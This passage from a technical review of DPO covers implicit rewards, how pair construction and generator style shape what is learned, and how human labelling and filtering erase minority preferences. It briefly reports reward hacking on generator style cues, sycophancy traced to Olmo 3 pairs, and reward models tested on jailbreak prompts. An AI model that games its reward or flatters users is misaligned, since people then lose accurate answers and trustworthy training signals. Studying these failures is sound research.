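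The token explanation accounts for the first pattern. It also implies that the explicit model should lose its advantage on a new subject, but it doesn't explain why the implicit reward leads by 22 points on mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave that question open, and that lead is a good reason not to call the implicit reward worse in general.

The gap of more than 10 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also differs from the nearly equal results that Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. Razin and colleagues argue that even test pairs from the same dataset differ partly in wording from the training pairs. The amount of training may matter as well, because repeated passes over few examples give a model more opportunity to memorise particular words. Razin and colleagues went through their small sample five times, until both rewards ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly,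 whereas Lin and colleagues made one pass for the explicit models and two for DPO.

The researchers ruled out some simpler causes on Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern persisted when they changed the learning rate or β, when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when the explicit model averaged the hidden vectors of all response tokens instead of using only the last one.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, found a similar dependence on the test in mathematical reasoning. They sampled solutions from a fine-tuned model, trained rewards on pairs of correct and incorrect ones, and used each reward to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 new solutions from the same model. A second test, ProcessBench, required the rewards to locate the wrong step in solutions written in an unfamiliar format. The table shows the accuracy of the picked solutions and the F1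 scores for locating errors, both out of 100:

| Base model | Picking: explicit | Picking: DPO | Locating errors: explicit | Locating errors: DPO | Locating errors: retrained log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1 | 26.3 | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3 | 46.7 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.3 | 7.7 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 19.9 | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |

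DPO's implicit reward was competitive at picking solutions but mostly weaker at finding errors. The error-finding test changes both the format and how much text is scored, so it can't show which change caused the weaker results.

The last column suggests a remedy. It comes from a reward that still uses the log-ratio between two models, but is trained so that its score at every point in a solution predicts whether the final answer will be correct. DPO's loss, by contrast, constrains only the total score for a finished response, not how that total is divided among the steps. Gao and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio isn't inherently unsuitable as a reward, and that the problem is what it is trained to represent.

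### Must a good judge be able to write the answer?

A rival explanation for the gap is that DPO trains a single network both to identify good responses and to generate them, while an explicit reward model only has to identify them. If generating good responses is harder than identifying them, the implicit reward should be harder to learn.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can rank responses correctly even if the policy almost never generates a correct one. The implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while the policy's probability of generating a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference policy's. At δ = β = 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that does so about three times in a trillion can still rank all answers perfectly.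 This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed from the reference policy, and a very unlikely response can become several times more likely and still be very unlikely.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one in a large network is much harder in general. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 pairs, each with a valid and an invalid route through ten points:

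| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes generated | Not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its policy produced no valid routes when prompted once for each network in the training and test sets.

This disproves the strong claim that an implicit reward can judge only as well as its policy can write, but learning to write may still interfere with learning to judge. The task also suits a reward that adds up token scores, because a route goes wrong at a specific step, where it jumps between two unconnected points, while the quality of an essay can rarely be traced to one place.

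The 2025 workshop paper *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues for a version of the difficulty account. It reports that producing good answers is generally harder than telling good from bad, and that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit well. This is compatible with the Hamiltonian result, since a task can be harder to learn without being impossible. The paper also attributes slow learning to large vocabularies with many rare tokens, which is close to the token explanation.

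To fix this, the paper proposes removing the log-softmax from the implicit reward. The log-softmax turns the network's raw token scores into log-probabilities. Removing it may help with long responses, and the paper reports that doing so makes the implicit reward more effective. But it would not help in the setting of Theorem 2, because the log-softmax subtracts the same amount from the scores of two one-token responses to the same prompt, so removing it leaves their difference unchanged.

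The evidence is currently stronger for the token explanation, because it correctly predicted which kinds of test the implicit reward would do poorly on. The difficulty explanation may still be right about why DPO often produces worse policies than RLHF, which is what Swamy and colleagues used it to explain. Razin and colleagues accept that possibility, even though the difficulty explanation doesn't explain the difference in ranking accuracy.

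### Ranking accuracy and the policy's own responses

The Hamiltonian policy is an extreme case of good ranking with useless output. Less extreme cases are possible because a ranking test counts every pair equally, even when the policy is unlikely to write either response, while users mostly see responses to which the policy gives high probability. Likelihood displacement can move much of that probability to text that appears in no test pair without changing the ranking accuracy.

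The loss has a similar limitation, because a policy with a lower DPO loss than another can also have a lower win rate. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) reports such cases in a setting where the true preferences are known. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* studies how often policies give the chosen response the higher probability, and it doesn't recommend that figure as a measure of model quality either. Length alone can distort the figure, since a longer response tends to have a lower total probability.

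Accuracy can also mislead developers choosing an explicit reward model for reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports experiments in which accuracy on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, correlated negatively with how much the trained language models improved. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted improvement substantially better. Zhou and Li give a similar warning about their own benchmark, but they did not train policies as a follow-up.

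Ranking accuracy matters most directly when a developer uses the implicit reward as a judge, for instance to choose among sampled responses or to label new pairs. Errors on unfamiliar wording then carry over into the output or the next round of training data. The best test pairs resemble the responses the reward will have to judge, since the accuracy of a single implicit reward ranged from 58% to 83% across tests in the UltraFeedback experiment.

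Even on well-chosen pairs, a high score means only that the reward's rankings match the labeller's, including any bias towards long answers.

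## Which properties of the pairs decide what is learned

The DPO loss on a pair is low when the implicit reward is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Any feature that helps distinguish chosen from rejected responses can therefore become part of the reward, even if the labeller never cared about it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting policy. The formula uses only how often each response appears among the chosen and the rejected ones, so it doesn't assume a model of how labellers choose.

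### The frequency ratio

For a single prompt, let w(y) be the share of chosen responses that are y, and l(y) the share of rejected responses that are y. Pan and colleagues assume that the chosen and rejected responses in a pair are independent draws from w and l.

Suppose someone sees two responses from one pair, A and B, and has to guess which is the chosen one. A pair with A chosen and B rejected occurs with probability w(A) × l(B), and the opposite pair with probability w(B) × l(A). Therefore

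P(A is the chosen one) = w(A) × l(B) / [ w(A) × l(B) + w(B) × l(A) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by w(A) × l(B) gives a logistic function:

P(A is the chosen one) = σ( log[ w(A)/l(A) ] − log[ w(B)/l(B) ] )

DPO predicts the same probability as σ(reward margin), and its average loss is lowest when the prediction matches the true probability. The best implicit reward is therefore log( w(y)/l(y) ), apart from a constant. Setting β log( π(y)/ref(y) ) equal to this and solving for π gives

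π(y) = constant × ref(y) × ( w(y)/l(y) )^(1/β)

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. RLHF would produce the same policy if its reward were log( w(y)/l(y) ). In effect, a response earns reward for being more typical of the chosen responses than of the rejected ones.

Suppose that 30% of chosen responses contain a bulleted list, against 10% of rejected responses and 20% of the reference policy's, and that the chosen and rejected responses don't differ in any other way. The frequency ratio is 30/10, or 3, for responses with a list and 70/90, or 0.78, for those without. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a list by 3/0.78, or 3.86. The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.96. A smaller β raises the multiplier to a higher power:

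| β | Share of responses with a list under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, the best policy writes a list almost every time, although 70% of the chosen responses contain no list. Real training usually stops well before reaching this policy, but it moves the model in the same direction.

Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, but the formula sets no such limit in general. They point to the case in which β is 1 and the reference policy wrote the rejected responses. Then l and ref cancel, and the policy matches the chosen responses exactly, so 30% of its responses would contain a list. At β = 0.1, which they use in their experiments, the same frequencies give 98%, so the claim has to rest on experiments.

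Independence is also a strong assumption for labelled data. If every pair consists of the same two responses, A and B, and 80% of labellers choose A, DPO's best margin is 1.39, but the frequency formula gives 2.77 because w(A)/l(A) is 4 and w(B)/l(B) is 1/4. The assumption holds when one model writes every chosen response and another model separately writes every rejected one. The best implicit reward then measures how much more likely the first model is than the second to write a given text, so it tracks quality only to the extent that quality distinguishes the two models.

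### Responses missing from the data

The formula gives no value for a response that appears in neither group. Pan and colleagues prove that a training step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, however good it is. For responses in the data, they compare the actual win rate with the rate predicted by the current implicit reward. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, training makes it more likely when the predicted rate is 50%, as it always is at the start, and less likely if the prediction has reached 85%.

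The proof assumes that training can adjust the log-ratio of each response independently. Even under that assumption, probabilities must add up to 1, so responses outside the dataset must offset any net change in the total probability of those inside it, as they do in likelihood displacement. In a real network, all responses also share the same weights, so a training step on one pair affects many others. The theorem is still a useful warning about coverage, because a dataset that compares only mediocre answers with bad ones contains no direct evidence about excellent answers.

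Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how far shared weights can carry a model beyond its data. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses that differed in their number of bold section headings:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
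| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with three headings | 6.1 |

No response in the preference pairs had more than three headings, but after DPO the model formatted nearly every word as a heading. The pairs trained the model to use more headings, and nothing in the data set a limit on how many.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Researchers disagree about whether DPO needs good chosen responses or mainly a clear difference in quality. Pan and colleagues tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had gone through SFT but no preference training. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and ranked them with an explicit reward model. In one set of runs the best response was always the chosen one and the quality of the rejected response varied. In the other set the worst response was always the rejected one and the quality of the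 chosen response varied. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%:

| Quality of the other response | Best response always chosen | Worst response always rejected |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Best against worst | 36.5% | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best quality added 10.7 points. Replacing high-quality rejected responses with the worst ones added only 2.9 points, even though it widened the average score gap more than the first change did.

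A second experiment controlled the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Improving the quality of the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gaps were similar, while widening the gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical. The paper also credits the gap with 3.0 to 4.6 points, but the datasets with wider gaps in those comparisons also had higher-quality chosen responses. The effect of chosen-response quality was much smaller on MMLU and GSM8K, at 0.7 to 3.0 points, so the large figures apply mainly to chat as scored by an AI judge.

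Pan and colleagues also describe a case in which the rejected responses hardly matter. The chosen responses are fixed, and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is always 1. As long as every pair has about the same weight, the push against rejected responses therefore cancels on average, and training is roughly SFT on the chosen responses with a small KL penalty. In their UltraFeedback test, this form of DPO scored 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

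### Learning from weak responses

The cancellation doesn't occur when a weaker model writes the rejected responses, as in the data Geng and colleagues use. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are no better than its own. They started from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT and built pairs without a judge by marking the larger model's response as chosen. For comparison, they used the Tülu 3 preference data, which includes responses from models of 70 billion parameters or more and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000.

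| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Many generators | 63.0 |

The best small pair's 0.4-point lead in the average over 11 benchmarks comes from AlpacaEval 2. On the other ten, the two datasets tie at 66.1. Matching the Tülu 3 data is still striking, because the responses came from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Model size was also a fairly accurate preference label. It matched GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

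Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a direction and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Suppose the model being trained has a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction, and two teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3. Imitating even the better teacher would make the model less accurate. But subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's leaves a component of 0.2 along the true direction. The rest of the difference is error, which in a space of many dimensions is unlikely to line up with the model's errors. A limited amount of training on the difference therefore improves the model, but too much also makes it learn the teachers' errors.

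These results conflict less with Pan and colleagues' results than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the average quality gap up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until the model generating them was about as good as the model being trained. Pan and colleagues' weaker chosen responses may have been below that level, and their quality gaps may already have been past the point where performance levels off. This is hard to check because the papers measure quality on different scales. On AlpacaEval 2, training on pairs from the two small Qwen models gave a score of 36.1%, close to the 36.5% that Pan and colleagues got with their best responses.

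Two of the 21 pairings, Qwen 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. In both, the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the harm came from lowering the probability of responses much better than the model's own.

### How Olmo 3 builds its pairs

Ettinger and colleagues adopted delta learning for Olmo 3. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, over 200,000 prompts. SFT on the chosen responses alone lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter development model from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

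Unlike the small Qwen models, Qwen3 32B was much stronger than the model being trained, scoring 83.2 on these benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that imitation failed because the model being trained had already seen better responses during SFT. Whatever the reason, the pairs contained information that the chosen responses alone did not.

The Olmo 3 chat models combine these pairs with others that a GPT model judged. The team first updated the older judging method with a better judge and stronger generators, but this brought no improvement. They attribute the failure to a lack of contrast, because nearly all the generators were good. Adding weak generators and always rejecting the worst response solved the problem:

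| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs, updated generators and judge | 55.4 |
| Judged pairs, with weak generators and the worst response rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 |

Both methods favoured long answers. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the chosen response was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This filter lowered some benchmark scores after DPO but gave better results after the later reinforcement learning stage.

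Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. Adding code prompts lowered code scores, so a prompt's subject is a poor guide to what the model learns from the pair.

The same pairs can also have different effects on different networks. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO on the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. At first, DPO made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT, although the same recipe caused no such drop in an ordinary network. The developers had configured the mechanisms that balance the load between experts for higher learning rates. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning.

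### When style reveals the generator

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference between their writing helps predict the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this can spoil the data. They started with a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, which contained responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with those of a larger and a smaller model from one family, using five such pairs in turn. On OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, with a range of −0.88 to +0.67.

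Their explanation starts from a simple formula. If a feature appears in a share p of one generator's responses and a share q of the other's, someone who guesses the label from that feature alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p − q|/2

For the bulleted lists in the earlier example, with shares of 30% and 10%, this is 60%. DPO can strongly amplify even such a seemingly weak cue at a low β, as the frequency formula shows. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the cue. When the pairs come from many models, one that often uses lists writes some of the chosen responses and some of the rejected ones, so lists predict the label less well. They can still predict it to some extent if better models tend to use lists more often.

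In the Qwen and Gemma data, the chosen response was the longer one in 81% to 87% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset. The OLMo pairs had little length bias, but formatting often revealed which generator wrote a response. Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier on answers to GSM8K problems, using 11 formatting features such as bold text and boxed results. For two pairs of generators, its AUROC scores were 83% and 100%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

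Curci and colleagues also found that the implicit reward ranked single-pair training data about 27 points more accurately than the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. They interpret this as reward hacking. But replacing the responses could also have changed the real difference in quality within each pair, which would make the pairs easier to rank even without reward hacking. No experiment removed the style cues while leaving quality unchanged.

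Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, come closer to isolating the effect because they changed only the labels. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered the same 60,000 prompts. In one dataset a reward model picked the better response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. The AlpacaEval win rates were:

| Model | Before training | Reward model's labels | Gemma always chosen |
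|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 12.6% | 14.1% | 13.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 14.2% | 20.0% | 10.3% |

Training with the fixed labels made the models copy features of Gemma's writing, such as its use of emojis. Some of the damage may have come from the 30% of pairs in which Mistral's answer was better, so the comparison doesn't show that style caused all of it. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, the smaller model did slightly better with the fixed labels.

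Huang and Goyal propose choosing pairs with a large reward gap and few other differences. Their score for a pair is roughly the reward gap divided by the sum of the amount of text that differs and the difference in log-probability under the reference policy. Across datasets, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. Choosing pairs with similar text does not necessarily cause likelihood displacement, which depends on how similar the responses' hidden vectors are.

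### Why the delta learning results differ

Geng and colleagues also tested their method on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, a larger relative of the model Curci and colleagues used. Training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B gave an average score of 55.0, against 54.8 for OLMo 2's own judged data. The opposite results on similar models suggest that the outcome depends on details of the set-up.

The strength of the model that generated the rejected responses is one likely cause. Curci and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model solved 52% of GSM8K problems before DPO. In three of their five datasets, the rejected responses came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, which solved 67%, or Gemma-2-9B, which solved 80%. DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were often better than the model's own, as in the two pairings that hurt performance in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Those three datasets lowered the average,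 while the two with rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B raised it slightly. Even the better of those two added only 0.67 points, far less than the original data did, so the generator's strength can't be the whole explanation.

Training settings may account for some of the rest. Curci and colleagues ran a fixed 1,000 steps with a length-normalised version of the loss. High learning rates damaged the models trained on single-pair data, so the researchers extended the search to rates as low as 10⁻⁸. Such low rates barely change a model, which could help explain why many of the averages were close to zero. Most of their other test models were also finished chat models, with less to gain from preference training. The choice of benchmarks matters less, since Geng and colleagues' best small pair still improved the average by more than four points with AlpacaEval 2 excluded.

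Curci and colleagues tested the style explanation indirectly by drawing responses from nine models. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark results and always marked the response from the higher tier as chosen:

| Model trained | Single pairs, average | Nine generators, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
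| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

More generators helped three of the four models but recovered less than half of the gap to the original data, so the judge seems to contribute something beyond diversity. Unlike labels based on model size or tier, a judge's labels can favour the weaker model when it wrote the better answer.

Pairs from two generators are easy to produce and can work well, especially when the generator of the rejected responses is clearly weaker than the model being trained. Mixing them with judged pairs, as Olmo 3 does, makes the generator's identity a less reliable guide to which response is preferred. Filtering by length removes one obvious cue, but the model can still learn less visible traits from the generators, including the sycophancy linked to the Olmo 3 pairs, which a later section discusses.

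### What on-policy pairs add

When the model being trained writes both responses in a pair, knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help predict whether it is the preferred one. Training also focuses on responses that the model is likely to produce. Lowering the probability of a bad response that the model would almost never write frees very little probability for better ones.

Pan and colleagues measured the effect of adding a small share of the model's own responses to their UltraFeedback pairs. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, Tülu-3-8B-SFT wrote eight responses, and the reward model compared the best of them with the existing chosen response. The better of the two became the chosen one and the other became the rejected one. The win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

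| Share of pairs with the model's own responses | Strong chosen responses | Weak chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

A small share of on-policy pairs was enough to help, and it helped much more when the existing chosen responses were good. With strong chosen responses, GSM8K accuracy also rose from 80.8% to 82.2% at the 10% share, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Most of these pairs were only partly on-policy, because one of the two responses still came from another model.

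Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on fully on-policy data, in which the model wrote both responses in each pair, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 12.6% to 22.4%. Pairs written entirely by Gemma or Mistral gave 15.9% and 15.5% respectively, and pairs with one response from each gave 14.1%. For LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, pairs written by Gemma did better than the model's own, at 24.6% against 22.8%. The single-generator datasets also had an advantage over the mixed one, because they paired the best and worst of five samples, while the mixed dataset had only one sample from each model.

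Pan and colleagues kept the share of on-policy data at 20% or below because earlier work had reported unstable training with too much of it. Huang and Goyal found that a fully on-policy dataset can still work well, so a developer has to find the right share by testing. On-policy pairs also make the labeller more important. When one model writes both responses, the source of a response cannot substitute for a judgement of its quality, so the labels alone determine which of the model's habits training strengthens.

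## What human labels put into the model

A human label depends on the labeller's taste and on the developers, who write the instructions, recruit and pay the labellers, and decide what to do when labellers disagree. Each of these choices can change which response DPO makes more likely.

### How people produce the labels

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the company recruited US workers through the freelance site Upwork and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. At one stage, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. A worker wrote a message to the model, saw two replies, picked one and continued the conversation from there.

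Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but it didn't expect them to check many facts. They often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, but low agreement doesn't always mean careless work. When Anthropic had workers review one another's conversations, those who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because choosing between the replies was harder.

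In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a more closely managed project at NVIDIA. They took prompts from real conversations with chatbots, had 17 models write the responses, and collected three to five labels per pair. The dataset has about 40,000 pairs. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Labellers needed a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the relevant language for tasks in the 13 languages other than English.

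The data are less global than the number of countries suggests. For general questions, 85% of the labellers were in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. People in mainland China were the largest group for the multilingual questions, at 12.9%, but none of them labelled the general ones.

NVIDIA also decided many matters of taste in advance through its instructions. Labellers had to put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. NVIDIA told them to favour responses that used lists, tables or paragraphs to make the text easier to read, and to lean towards the shorter of two responses that seemed equally good. A model trained on these labels therefore learns some of NVIDIA's preferences along with the labellers' own. The project also excluded unsafe requests and questions seeking medical, legal or financial advice, so the labels contain no direct evidence of what people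 prefer in those cases.

The guidelines ask each labeller to write at least 50 words on each response and 10 on the comparison, or at least 110 words per pair, and they forbid AI tools. Scale AI, the contractor for the English questions, sets pay by project, skill and local living costs. Translated, which handled the other languages, pays at least the local minimum wage. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic tried to pay well above California's minimum wage, but Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations.

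### How filtering removes disagreement

Published agreement figures depend heavily on when researchers measure them. A common measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of only 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs, where labellers' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs. *HelpSteer2* (2024), on an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 1,000 US labellers, gives the figures at each stage of cleaning:

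| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 helpfulness scores, as collected | 0.465 |
| After quality checks, keeping the three labels that agree most | 0.706 |
| After also removing the 10% of samples with large disagreements | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer3 preferences, after similar filtering | 0.890 |

The last row comes from a different task, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The first three rows show that much of the final agreement came from removing labels that disagreed.

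Suppose five people label a pair for HelpSteer3. Three prefer the short response and two prefer the long one, all with equal strength. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels that agree most, so the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous preference for the short response. They drop a pair if any labeller judged that neither response was valid. They also drop it if the three remaining labels still differ widely, which they take as a sign that the task was too subjective or that labellers missed something. This filtering removes minority tastes along with careless mistakes because it can't distinguish between them.

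Anthropic handled weak preferences differently. It discarded comparisons in which the worker chose the weakest available preference, and gave all the others equal weight.

### What happens to a 60/40 split

Even without filtering, DPO can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform policy. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. By the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the odds of a short answer by

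exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 0.1 the factor is about 58, as in the earlier KTO example. A policy that began with equal numbers of short and long answers ends at about 98% short, so the 40% who wanted a long answer almost never get one. If developers first reduce every pair to the majority vote of five labellers, the short answer wins 68% of pairs, and the result is more extreme still:

| β | Short answers, one label per pair | Short answers, majority of five |
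|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.95% |

Only the policy trained at β = 1 on unfiltered labels reproduces the split in the population. These policies are exact optima, which real training runs seldom reach. The mismatch in the other policies is expected, because the RLHF objective rewards a policy for its average score, which rises when the policy writes the more popular answer more often.

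### One reward for two groups

The labels in this example don't record who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion in the instructions.

"Distributional Preference Learning" describes a company that trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. High-income students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. As an invented illustration, suppose the information is worth +10 to the 20% of students who are poor and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But the labels record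 only that 80% of students prefer the response without it. With β = 0.1, a model that initially mentioned the grant in half its responses would end up mentioning it in about one in a million.

A label records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. Researchers have proved that, for this reason, no method can always recover the average benefit to users from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) also point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when users' preferences differ, it isn't clear that RLHF or DPO satisfies them even on average.

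With more than two responses, the ranking can also depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each one wins. DPO minimises the same loss, so its implicit reward follows the same rule if the policy is flexible enough. In an invented example, 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

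| Response | Wins | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. If C were not in the dataset, A would get the highest reward. Labellers who know this have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A to B falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first.

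HH-RLHF has hidden context of its own, because workers labelled one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer:

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
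| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

The last column comes from a second kind of reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Here r² is the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. It drops when the two criteria are mixed, so a developer can detect the conflict without knowing which label followed which criterion. In one version, scoring each response near the bottom of its predicted range also cut the rate of harmful choices on the combined data to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. DPO's implicit reward gives only one number per response, not a range.

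A developer who wants to train a policy for each group of labellers may first need to find the groups in the labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* shows that choices between two responses aren't enough to identify hidden types of user, but rankings of three or more are. For example, suppose each person labels one pair. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would distinguish these populations, because the first would produce only two of the six possible orders. The paper also adapts DPO to discover types of labeller and train a mixture of models for them.

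A simple loss isn't sufficient even when the user groups are known. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali et al., 2025), full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy as the data grow, but no direct loss, including DPO's, can do this while also using the data efficiently.

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, reach a more hopeful result about a different kind of diversity. In their model, each value has two clusters of prompts, such as cautious and reckless statements about money, and the policy has to endorse one cluster and reject the other. With K values and Q examples per cluster, they prove that under certain conditions the error rate on new prompts is at most

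2 × K × Q² × exp(−Q/45)

with high probability. For 10 values, guaranteeing an error below 5% takes about 880 examples per cluster. For 100 values it takes about 995, so the requirement for each value grows slowly. These numbers are what the proof needs, and real training may need fewer. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 with DPO on between one and 16 personality traits, reward margins did grow more slowly with more traits.

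Every value in this model has its own prompts and its own correct answers, so no two groups give opposite labels to the same pair, unlike in the 60/40 example. The theorem therefore supports the claim that DPO can learn many values at once, but it doesn't apply when people's values conflict.

### Labels that favour agreement

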